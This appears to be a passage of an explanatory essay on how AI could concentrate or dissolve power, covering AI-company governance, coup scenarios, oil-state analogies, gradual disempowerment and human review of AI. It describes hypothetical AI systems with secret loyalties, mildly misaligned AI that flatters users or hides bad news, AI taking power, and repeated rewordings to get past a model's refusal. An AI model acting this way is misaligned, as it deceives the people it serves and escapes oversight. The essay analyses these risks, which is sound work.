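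### Who controls a developer?

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Buyers would own part of the company but have little control over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that its seven founders own, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If all the other shares together had 1,000 votes, the founders' share would have about 1,004:

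1,004 ÷ (1,004 + 1,000) ≈ 50.1%

Even if every other shareholder voted the other way, they could still lose. Investors who wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms to win back its contracts could not force it to by voting. Many of the company's business partners also hold non-voting shares, so they can't use their stakes to take control.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. In principle, they could appoint a board that dismisses Amodei. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave. He considers the trust a good governance body, but not one focused on AI safety.

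The social media company Meta, which also develops AI, is simpler. Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. Someone who owned 10% of a company entirely in ten-vote shares, with everyone else holding ordinary ones, would have a majority:

(10 × 10) ÷ (10 × 10 + 90 × 1) ≈ 53%

Zuckerberg can therefore choose Meta's whole board himself, with no trust in between. He would lose his majority if he sold enough of his shares, but Anthropic's founders would keep their control because their special share has a fixed percentage of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that they have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

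Control is less concentrated at Anthropic than at Meta because several founders and a group of trustees share it. They are still very few people to control a system that banks, hospitals and armies may depend on. Outside auditors and published rules for how a model behaves could constrain them, but neither gives customers a vote.

### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed experts between April and June 2026 about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expect only a few actors, defined as two or three, to be able to build the most advanced AI, while 54% expect that ability to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Their *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that 75% expect non-state actors to gain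 leverage over the state.

Respondents were split almost evenly, but few were undecided. On a scale from 0 to 100, only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing, which few can afford, while the other expects new methods or chips to make it cheap. Answers also differed by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

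These figures are better evidence of what the foreign policy community thinks than of what will happen. The council recruited respondents from its own members and from partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Only 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI. The survey closed before the August and September rulings, which might have changed some respondents' views about leverage over the state.

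The experts may also disagree less than it seems from the numbers. If the best AI keeps improving, dozens of countries could have models better than today's by 2035 while two or three developers stay ahead of everyone else. An expert could call that outcome diffusion when thinking about access to useful AI, or concentration when thinking about military advantage.

### Could one developer pull away for good?

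A lead of a few months normally gives a developer only temporary power over its customers. Some people fear that AI which does AI research could make such a lead permanent, because the leader would use its AI to build a better one, which would do research even faster. Whether this could happen depends on how much of the research AI can do, how quickly further progress becomes harder, and whether rivals can keep up.

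Suppose AI doubles the speed of research after 12 months of work. The next doubling will be quicker only if it takes less than twice as much work, because the developer is now working at twice the speed. If each doubling needs *d* times as much work as the one before,

months for doubling *n* = 12 × (*d* ÷ 2)ⁿ⁻¹

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs 1.5 times as much work | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
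| Each needs 3 times as much work | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

In the first case, progress speeds up sharply until something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. In the second, progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer could change as research continues.

Experiments may also limit how much AI can speed up research. If waiting for test runs to finish takes up 40% of a research project, an AI that did the other 60% instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). A developer with more chips could run more tests at once, but its lead would then depend partly on Nvidia and the cloud companies.

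Even very fast progress would not by itself lengthen a developer's lead in time. If one developer automates its research three months before a rival and then works four times as fast, it will have made a year's progress at the old pace by the time the rival automates too. The gap in ability will have grown a great deal, but the rival will then also work four times as fast and make the same progress in three months. It will stay three months behind unless something slows it down or it learns from what the leader did.

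Three months could still be enough to do lasting damage if the leader's AI were so much better that it could win a war or break into its rivals' computers. This is the most worrying version of the argument, but it rests on reasoning alone. The AI would have to turn a research lead into power over factories, armies or governments before anyone reacted, and these often take longer than three months to change.

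Some evidence supports the first part of the argument. AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The source is a share prospectus, which is partly a sales document, but this is still a striking thing to tell investors. Anthropic evidently expects other developers to automate research too, which is a reason to doubt that only one would do so.

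Past leads in AI have not lasted. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google had comparable models within about a year. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model with similar results four months later. Rivals can hire one another's staff, read the same papers and train on a published model's answers. Knowing that something works also saves them from testing many ideas that don't.

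Those examples come from a time when people did most of the research and developers released their best models fairly soon. A developer that kept its strongest model secret would give rivals less to copy, and AI systems that do research don't leave to join a competitor. The leader could also use its profits to buy chips that a rival needs. Anthropic's computing commitments already total $800 billion, more than nearly every company and most governments can afford, so a contest among a few rich developers is more likely than one among dozens.

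A government could do more than any of this to prolong one developer's lead, by giving it chips and denying them to others. More than 60% of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey thought nationalising a leading AI lab would concentrate the ability to build advanced AI.

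## What happens when rulers and owners need fewer people?

A factory owner needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is an old explanation for why rulers and owners share power. Workers have won better pay by striking, taxpayers have demanded a say in how rulers spend their money, and soldiers have refused to fire on crowds. If AI could do all of their work, people would lose much of this bargaining power even if no law changed.

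The argument is probably right about the extreme case, in which AI does everything. What would happen before that point is much less clear, and some of the best evidence about that period comes from countries that found oil.

### Keeping sixty supporters or six

Selectorate theory links what a government provides to the number of people its leader depends on. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) call the supporters a leader needs to stay in office the winning coalition. These supporters belong to a larger group, the selectorate, which includes everyone with a chance of joining the coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for choosing his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In a modern democracy, it is all the voters.

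Suppose a ruler has 60 units of money to spend. Private rewards, such as government contracts or protection from prosecution, go only to supporters. Public goods, such as clean water and fair courts, benefit everyone in the country. In this example, they are worth 2 units to each person.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Private rewards | Public goods | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 each | 2 each | Public goods |
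| 30 | 2 each | 2 each | No preference |
| 6 | 10 each | 2 each | Private rewards |

A ruler who needs 60 supporters pleases them best by providing clean water, which everyone else gets too, but a ruler who needs only six does better to pay them directly. Even a well-meaning ruler faces this pressure, because a rival could offer the six supporters money to change sides.

Changing sides is risky, however, because the rival may not keep the defectors. If the selectorate has 600 people and a new ruler could pick any six, a defector has a 6 in 600 chance of being chosen. Defecting is therefore worth an expected 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 units, compared with 10 for staying loyal. As a talk in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains, a ruler has to pay supporters only enough to stop them defecting. A ruler with six supporters who are afraid to defect can therefore keep much of the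 money.

AI could shrink a ruler's winning coalition, the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, by replacing officials and soldiers. But in a democracy that coalition consists of voters, and automating the tax office doesn't take away anyone's vote. A prime minister who loses an election still has to leave, as long as courts, police and soldiers will enforce the result. AI would shrink a democratic leader's coalition mainly by making it possible to ignore an election.

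A coalition can also be smaller than it looks. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that in many Indian constituencies a local patron could deliver a block of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy a few patrons rather than many voters.

The theory predicts the direction of change better than exact numbers. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory's use for autocracies, questions whether its main concepts are useful in countries without formal rules for changing leaders. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a dictator depends on six people or sixty.

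### Five hundred chances to refuse

An order that needs many people gives each of them a chance to refuse. Suppose a ruler gives a plainly illegal order, and each person has a 1% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.99ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people. With 500 people this is about 0.7%, so somebody will almost certainly refuse. With five people it is about 95%, even though each of them is just as likely to refuse as each of the 500 was.

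How much a refusal matters depends on the job. On average, five of the 500 people would refuse, and if the order needs only 450, it will go ahead without them. But one person may be enough to stop it if she holds the only password, or if she tells a journalist in time for a court to act.

People also influence one another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher draws on a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a crisis act mainly on what they expect other soldiers to do. If the 500 people belong to 50 units of ten, and each unit decides as one, the chance that nobody refuses rises from 0.7% to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Shared expectations can also protect a constitution. Davidson thinks American soldiers would be very unlikely to help a president seize power, partly because they expect their colleagues to obey the law.

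When given an order, 500 copies of one AI model are more like one person than 500 people, because they share the same training. If there is a 1% chance that this training makes the model refuse the order, there is a 99% chance that none of the copies will refuse.

This can also work against the ruler, because if the developer has trained the model to refuse illegal orders and the training works, all 500 copies will refuse. A ruler can dismiss five officials who refuse and rely on the other 495, but when every copy refuses, there are no cooperative ones to bribe or promote. The ruler would have to retrain the model or find another supplier, as the Pentagon could when Anthropic rejected its terms.

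The ruler could also keep asking. Suppose the model refuses 99% of the time, and the ruler tries 500 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a model that rejects one wording will probably reject similar ones. Someone might also notice the first 499 attempts, if the system records them and the ruler doesn't control the records.

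### AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power in a country, even an established democracy. They worry most about coups led by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

Institutions could openly build AI systems to put a leader's orders above everything else. A human officer can refuse an order that conflicts with the law, but an AI system will do whatever its training and instructions lead it to do. The arrangement might still look like an ordinary chain of command, since presidents and generals have real authority. In an emergency, a government might deploy such a system before anyone had settled how it should respond to an unlawful order.

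Another is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think a senior figure at an AI developer would be best placed to arrange this. If AI systems did most of the work of building later ones, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next with few people in a position to notice. Better models could hide a loyalty more effectively than the crude examples known in 2025, but detection methods would also improve, and Davidson and his co-authors do not assume that either will prevail.

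The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos first was a mild example, although Anthropic gave access to many organisations, not only its own leaders. Exclusive access could be dangerous even if the army and civil service used no AI. If many groups had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check.

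All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems available in April 2025, when the report came out. The report assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons research and hacking. The two kinds of loyalty also matter much less until governments and armies rely heavily on AI. AI has improved quickly since then, but armies still consist of people. The report is therefore an argument about what could happen, and experiments support only a small part of it. It proposes safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties.

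Davidson notes in the AXRP interview that military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Elected leaders have more often removed the checks on their power gradually, as in Venezuela. Such leaders need many helpers and have to offer them some justification. AI could replace some of these helpers long before it could replace an army, so the gradual removal of checks seems a more likely danger in the near future than a military coup.

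Keeping power can be harder than taking it. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because discontent was widespread and the country could not function well without its people's cooperation. To do without that cooperation, a ruler would need AI that could keep hospitals, farms and power stations running, which is a much bigger job than running a president's office.

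### The comparison with oil states

Some writers predict that once AI produces most of a country's income, its government and companies will gain little from educating people or keeping them healthy, and will stop paying to do so. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the idea that governments of countries rich in oil or minerals often rule badly because they don't need their people's taxes.

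Most governments do need them at present. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, point out that taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that these taxes could raise, as a share of the whole economy:

maximum labour tax revenue = *s* ÷ (1 + *ε* × *s*)

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to workers, and *ε* measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of income, the maximum is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46% of the economy. If workers receive 10%, the maximum falls to 9.5%. A government would then have to raise most of its money from something other than wages, much as an oil state does.

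Political scientists disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo argued that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for the effects of oil. They used records going back to 1800, controlled for lasting differences between countries, and found no general tendency for oil to prevent democracy.

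Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the producers' rate. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments receiving more of the oil profits. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised oil fields or negotiated better contracts. Lall later filled gaps in the data with a different statistical method and reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross.

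Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend. This fits the idea that rulers share more power when they need taxpayers again, although another possible explanation is that rulers short of oil money struggle to pay the police.

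Andersen and Ross's explanation matters for AI because most of AI's profits would currently go to companies in a few countries. A government whose citizens rent American AI resembles an oil producer of the 1950s, when foreign companies kept the profits. It may lose tax revenue, but it doesn't gain an income that frees it from depending on its people. A government that nationalised a leading AI company, or taxed it heavily, would be more like an oil state after the 1970s.

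Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models. The tax could pay for schools and hospitals when taxes on wages no longer can, but it would also make the government depend on AI sales instead of workers for revenue.

Oil states also vary a great deal in how well their people live. Irwin and colleagues wrongly give Oman as an example of a state where most people live in abject poverty. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil income per person and was also a poor autocracy in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference arose because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on their people. On this account, people can have power over a ruler who doesn't need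 their taxes if they can still threaten his position.

Norway is the usual example of an oil state that avoided the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per person in a national fund. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that applies the argument to AI, fairly objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. But Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which doesn't imply that it would bring down an established democracy. Pensioners are another reason to doubt the argument, because they do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a lot on them, largely because they vote.

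AI could have a stronger effect than oil because oil can't do anyone's job. Even the richest oil state has to hire engineers, teachers and soldiers. However, oil brings in large profits because few countries have much of it, and AI may not stay scarce. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). AI might then replace workers without giving any ruler or company large profits to rely on.

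### What the labour figures show

American workers' pay and benefits now make up a smaller share of the value of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. This labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

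AI can't have caused most of that fall. The share has been between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010, so at least two thirds of the decline came before today's AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), says that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. The share is still falling, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). AI may account for some of this latest drop, but these figures can't show how much.

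The labour share is also an imperfect guide to bargaining power. Dockers might receive only 5% of a port's income, but if nobody else can unload the ships, a strike will stop all the port's business. Warehouse workers might receive half of their employer's income and still have little bargaining power, because the employer could replace them within a week.

Evidence about jobs is more direct. Barr said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had added some jobs, but seemed to be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment in American payroll records among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among their older colleagues held steady or grew. If this continues, employers may gain power over young applicants well before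 they can do without experienced staff.

People might keep working even if AI became better than them at everything. As long as computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use it where it adds the most value and leave other work to people. This is a good argument that jobs will survive, but it does little to show that workers will keep their bargaining power. If AI can do a job for £5 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person £6, and could replace striking workers once the software was ready.

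### Facial recognition and protest in China

If the threat of revolt makes rulers share their wealth, technology that prevents revolts could weaken people's position even if it replaces no workers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this in China by comparing local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local authorities bought more after unrest, and unrest was then lower in places that had bought more. To separate the technology's effect from other causes, the researchers used the weather, which affects how many people go out to protest. Weather that usually favoured protests had less effect on unrest where authorities had bought more facial-recognition AI.

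One likely reason is that a crowd no longer hides the people in it. Suppose 10,000 people join a march and the police have time to identify 100 of them. Each marcher then has a 1% chance of getting into trouble. If software can identify 5,000, the chance rises to 50%. Many people will then stay at home, which makes the march smaller and easier to police.

The companies that won these contracts then developed more new software for both commercial customers and the government. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, at least for a time.

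This is real-world evidence that AI can help an authoritarian government control its people. But China already had a powerful state with a large police force, and officers still had to act on what the cameras detected. The study doesn't establish that the same cameras would suppress protest in a country with independent courts, or that they would let a ruler manage with only a few police.

### How much automation would each step need?

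Some of these changes need only one piece of software, while others need AI and robots that can do almost everything.

| Change in power | Automation it needs | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Managers impose a policy without front-line staff checking each case | One office process | Observed, in Robodebt |
| Police discourage protest by identifying more people | One task, with officers still making arrests | Observed, in China |
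| A government can ignore wage earners as a source of money | AI that earns much of the national income, with the state receiving a large share | Argued, partly from oil states |
| A ruler can hold power with very few soldiers and police | Nearly all military and police work, including repairs and supply | Argued |
| Owners can run the economy without workers | Nearly all work, including physical work | Argued |

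The refusal example suggests that automation would weaken the check from human refusal slowly at first and then quickly. If AI replaced half of the 500 people, the chance that none of the remaining 250 refused would be 8%. With 90% replaced it would be 61%, and with 99% replaced, 95%. A government could therefore automate much of its work and still run a serious risk of refusal, as long as the remaining people decided independently and any one of them could stop the order.

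A ruler would not need to replace everyone, either. If 495 of 500 people lost their jobs, the remaining five might have great bargaining power, because the whole system would stop without them, but the ruler could afford to pay them very well. The other 495 would have no such bargaining power. The ruler could also choose which five to keep, so the chance that any of them refused would probably be well below 1%.

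## Could power pass to the AI systems themselves, or to no one?

A ruler who replaced 495 of 500 officials with AI would still expect to give the orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that introduced the idea, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this expectation could be wrong. They think gradual disempowerment could eventually affect owners and rulers as well as ordinary people.

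### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments mostly serve people today, though imperfectly. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people an influence that is easy to overlook. A supermarket stocks food that customers will pay for, and it must also treat its drivers and managers well enough that they turn up.

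If AI did this work, people would lose the influence they have because others need their work, as the comparison with oil states suggested. AI could also weaken the influence people have through voting and buying. A voter who relies on AI to explain a 2,000-page bill will understand it only as well as the AI explains it. People who lose their wages may buy a smaller share of what the economy sells.

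Suppose households account for 70 of an economy's 100 units of spending, and companies and governments account for the rest. Total spending then grows to 1,000 units, while household spending grows to 140. People can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%. Producers now have more reason to serve other buyers, such as automated companies that need chips and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer obtain basic necessities.

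Power could pass to AI systems, or to no one, without anyone wanting it to. If one haulage firm lets AI set its prices in seconds and a rival waits for a manager's approval, the rival may lose customers until it does the same. This pressure could begin long before AI fully replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. Such teams could win business even if the people on them had largely stopped following their own values.

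Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to regain it in another. Automated companies that earned most of a country's income could outspend everyone else on lobbying, and favourable laws would then raise their income further. If AI also produced most news and entertainment, people might see the change as normal and stop voting against it. People could then no longer count on one kind of power to protect them from another, because all would be changing together.

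But the same links can also protect people. Voters who still control their government can have it tax automated companies and use the money to keep household spending high. Much therefore depends on whether people lose influence everywhere at about the same time. Companies already lobby for favourable laws, but nobody has observed the whole process, so it remains a hypothesis.

### Why owners and rulers might lose control too

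If most people lost their influence, owners would still have their shares and presidents their offices, but a formal position does not always bring control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the King neither sets taxes nor decides how to spend the money. A shareholder could be in a similar position if AI ran the company and sent him reports he could not evaluate. He could order the company to slow down until he understood what it was doing, but it might then lose business to rivals whose owners demanded less explanation.

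The comparison with kings has a weakness, because kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled when a rival invaded. Later monarchs had good reason to give way peacefully after that. This history suggests that powerful people seldom lose power unless someone forces them out, and it is unclear who would force out the owners of AI companies.

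AI systems with aims of their own might take power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares Kulveit and colleagues' argument with work by Bales, who distinguishes domination from disenfranchisement. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people, while in disenfranchisement they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement does not require any AI system to seek power. If it resulted from thousands of automated companies and ministries reacting to one another, power would have passed to no one.

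Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar fear at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025. He said society might come to rely on AI it could not understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone intending harm (The Washington Times, 2025).

### Could aligned AI keep people in charge?

AI is aligned with someone if it reliably does what that person wants. Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that aligned AI would leave at least some people in control. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and receive the profits, and AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which films to watch, even if AI made all of them.

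Davidson also points out that only dozens of people control the leading countries and AI companies. Honest AI advisers would warn these people if they were about to lose control. The same people would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. He therefore expects the process to concentrate power in a small elite rather than take it from everyone. He guesses that universal disempowerment despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This guess comes from rough notes, but no one has a better estimate.

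The answer may depend on whom the AI is aligned with. A ministry's AI might follow the ministry's rules and protect the ministry's budget even when the minister wanted something else. If it instead obeyed a president personally, the president would keep control, but the country would have moved towards a dictatorship. Citizens would not have much power under either arrangement.

Another reply is that competition would continue even if every AI system were loyal. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to keep voluntarily giving AI more power even if developers solve alignment. According to Wilbin's summary of a podcast interview, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also argues that a perfectly aligned personal AI would not prevent a race to the bottom.

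How serious this is depends largely on whether staying in charge has a continuing cost. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI decide everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other keeps people involved and grows by 15%. After *t* years, the second company's share of their combined size is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (1.20 ÷ 1.15)ᵗ)

The second company's share falls to 40% after 10 years, 22% after 30 and 11% after 50. If it instead loses only one year's growth while making sure its AI will follow the owners' instructions, and then grows by 20% a year like its rival, its share falls to 45% and stays there. Davidson's view fits this one-off loss better, while Duvenaud's fits slower growth every year. A law requiring both companies to keep people involved would remove the careless company's advantage, but a government might hesitate to pass it if foreign rivals had no such law.

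Competition also rewards companies for serving their customers, and AI could help them do this much better. But customers sometimes prefer things that weaken their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Davidson replies that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who use it well. That is plausible for a habit that ruins someone's health, but less so for one that slowly makes everybody a little more dependent.

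Davidson finds the argument most interesting when AI is somewhat misaligned. Such AI might flatter its users or play down bad news without trying to seize power. He doubts this would last, because people could use AI to improve alignment. He also expects people to have time to respond if the problem is gradual.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects for a different reason. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as people organising against AI. Some resistance has already begun. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Jedlička is probably right that society would resist disempowerment, but a town that blocks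 a data centre may still depend on AI that runs elsewhere.

These objections rely on aligned AI to different degrees.

| Objection | Does it need AI that follows instructions? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can tell AI to protect their interests | Yes | A way to stay in charge without falling far behind rivals |
| People can use AI to defend themselves | Yes | Assistants about as good as those working against them |
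| Voters can tax and regulate | Partly, if AI helps to write or enforce the law | Elections that still decide who governs |
| Companies must serve customers | Partly, because a company must control its own AI | Customers who have money and can judge what they are buying |
| People will organise and resist | No | Enough warning and some way to apply pressure |

### What is human approval worth?

A common way to keep people in charge is to have someone approve what the AI recommends. This helps only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation.

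In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from AI, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

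Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern outside medicine in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people short reasoning problems in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when they were wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers improved performance, but wrong advice still reduced it.

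These experiments are good evidence that people often fail to correct AI, but the exact rates may not apply to ordinary work. The researchers included many more mistakes than a good AI system would make. Reviewers in real jobs may have more time and more reason to be careful, but they may also stop looking closely if the AI is nearly always right.

Even a few unnecessary corrections can cancel out the benefit of review. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches one in five of the wrong ones prevents 10 mistakes. If she also overrules 1% of the 950 good ones, she introduces 9 or 10 new mistakes, about as many as she prevented.

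Reviewers do better when they know something the AI doesn't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, there will be fewer tasks on which a human reviewer adds much.

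However, people can often judge results without following the work. Few patients can check a surgeon's technique, but a hospital can compare how many of each surgeon's patients recover. A city could also judge AI that runs its buses by results, and would learn within weeks whether the buses had become more punctual. But it might take decades to learn whether an AI system had chosen a good pension policy, and by then it would be too late for the city's pensioners to save more.

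### Delegating a task, a policy or the final say

The bus example can also show how much a city gives up when it delegates a decision.

| What the city gives to AI | Example | How the city could change course |
|---|---|---|
| A task | Scheduling buses to meet the council's targets | Change the targets or the software |
| A policy choice | Deciding how much to spend on buses and which districts get them | Overrule the decision |
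| The ability to take the decision back | Permanent authority over transport, or a network that nobody else can run | No realistic way |

A city could lose the ability to take decisions back from AI without voting to give it up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it, and notes that formal authority could remain. For example, a council might keep the legal right to switch off the AI that schedules its buses, but if the last human scheduler had retired ten years earlier, using that right would stop the buses. This could happen even if each decision to automate another task was sensible by itself.

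Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That is a good reason to delegate many tasks and perhaps some policy choices, but a weaker reason to give up the final say, which would be most valuable if the AI turned out to be worse than people had thought. But to keep the final say, the city must pay for trained schedulers it rarely needs, and a foolish council could use its power to undo good decisions.

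### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how many decisions people should hand to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions. They said some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep control. Mills described this view as common inside the company.

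Mills linked this view to remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he has said that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

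Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he too used the phrase "a terrible idea", in his case about letting AI govern. He said he had mixed views on AI completing whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said people may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without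 actually doing anything different in their products".

Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. His February remark is consistent with his later position if he meant tasks such as driving, but less so if "life-critical" cases include deciding which patients receive scarce organs, which is also a policy choice.

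In these statements, Amodei, Altman and Wang all opposed handing society over to AI. The view that Mills attributed to some Anthropic employees comes closer to giving up the final say, but it is unclear from her account whether they would want a way to take authority back. None of the three leaders explained how to tell when many delegated tasks had added up to a handover.

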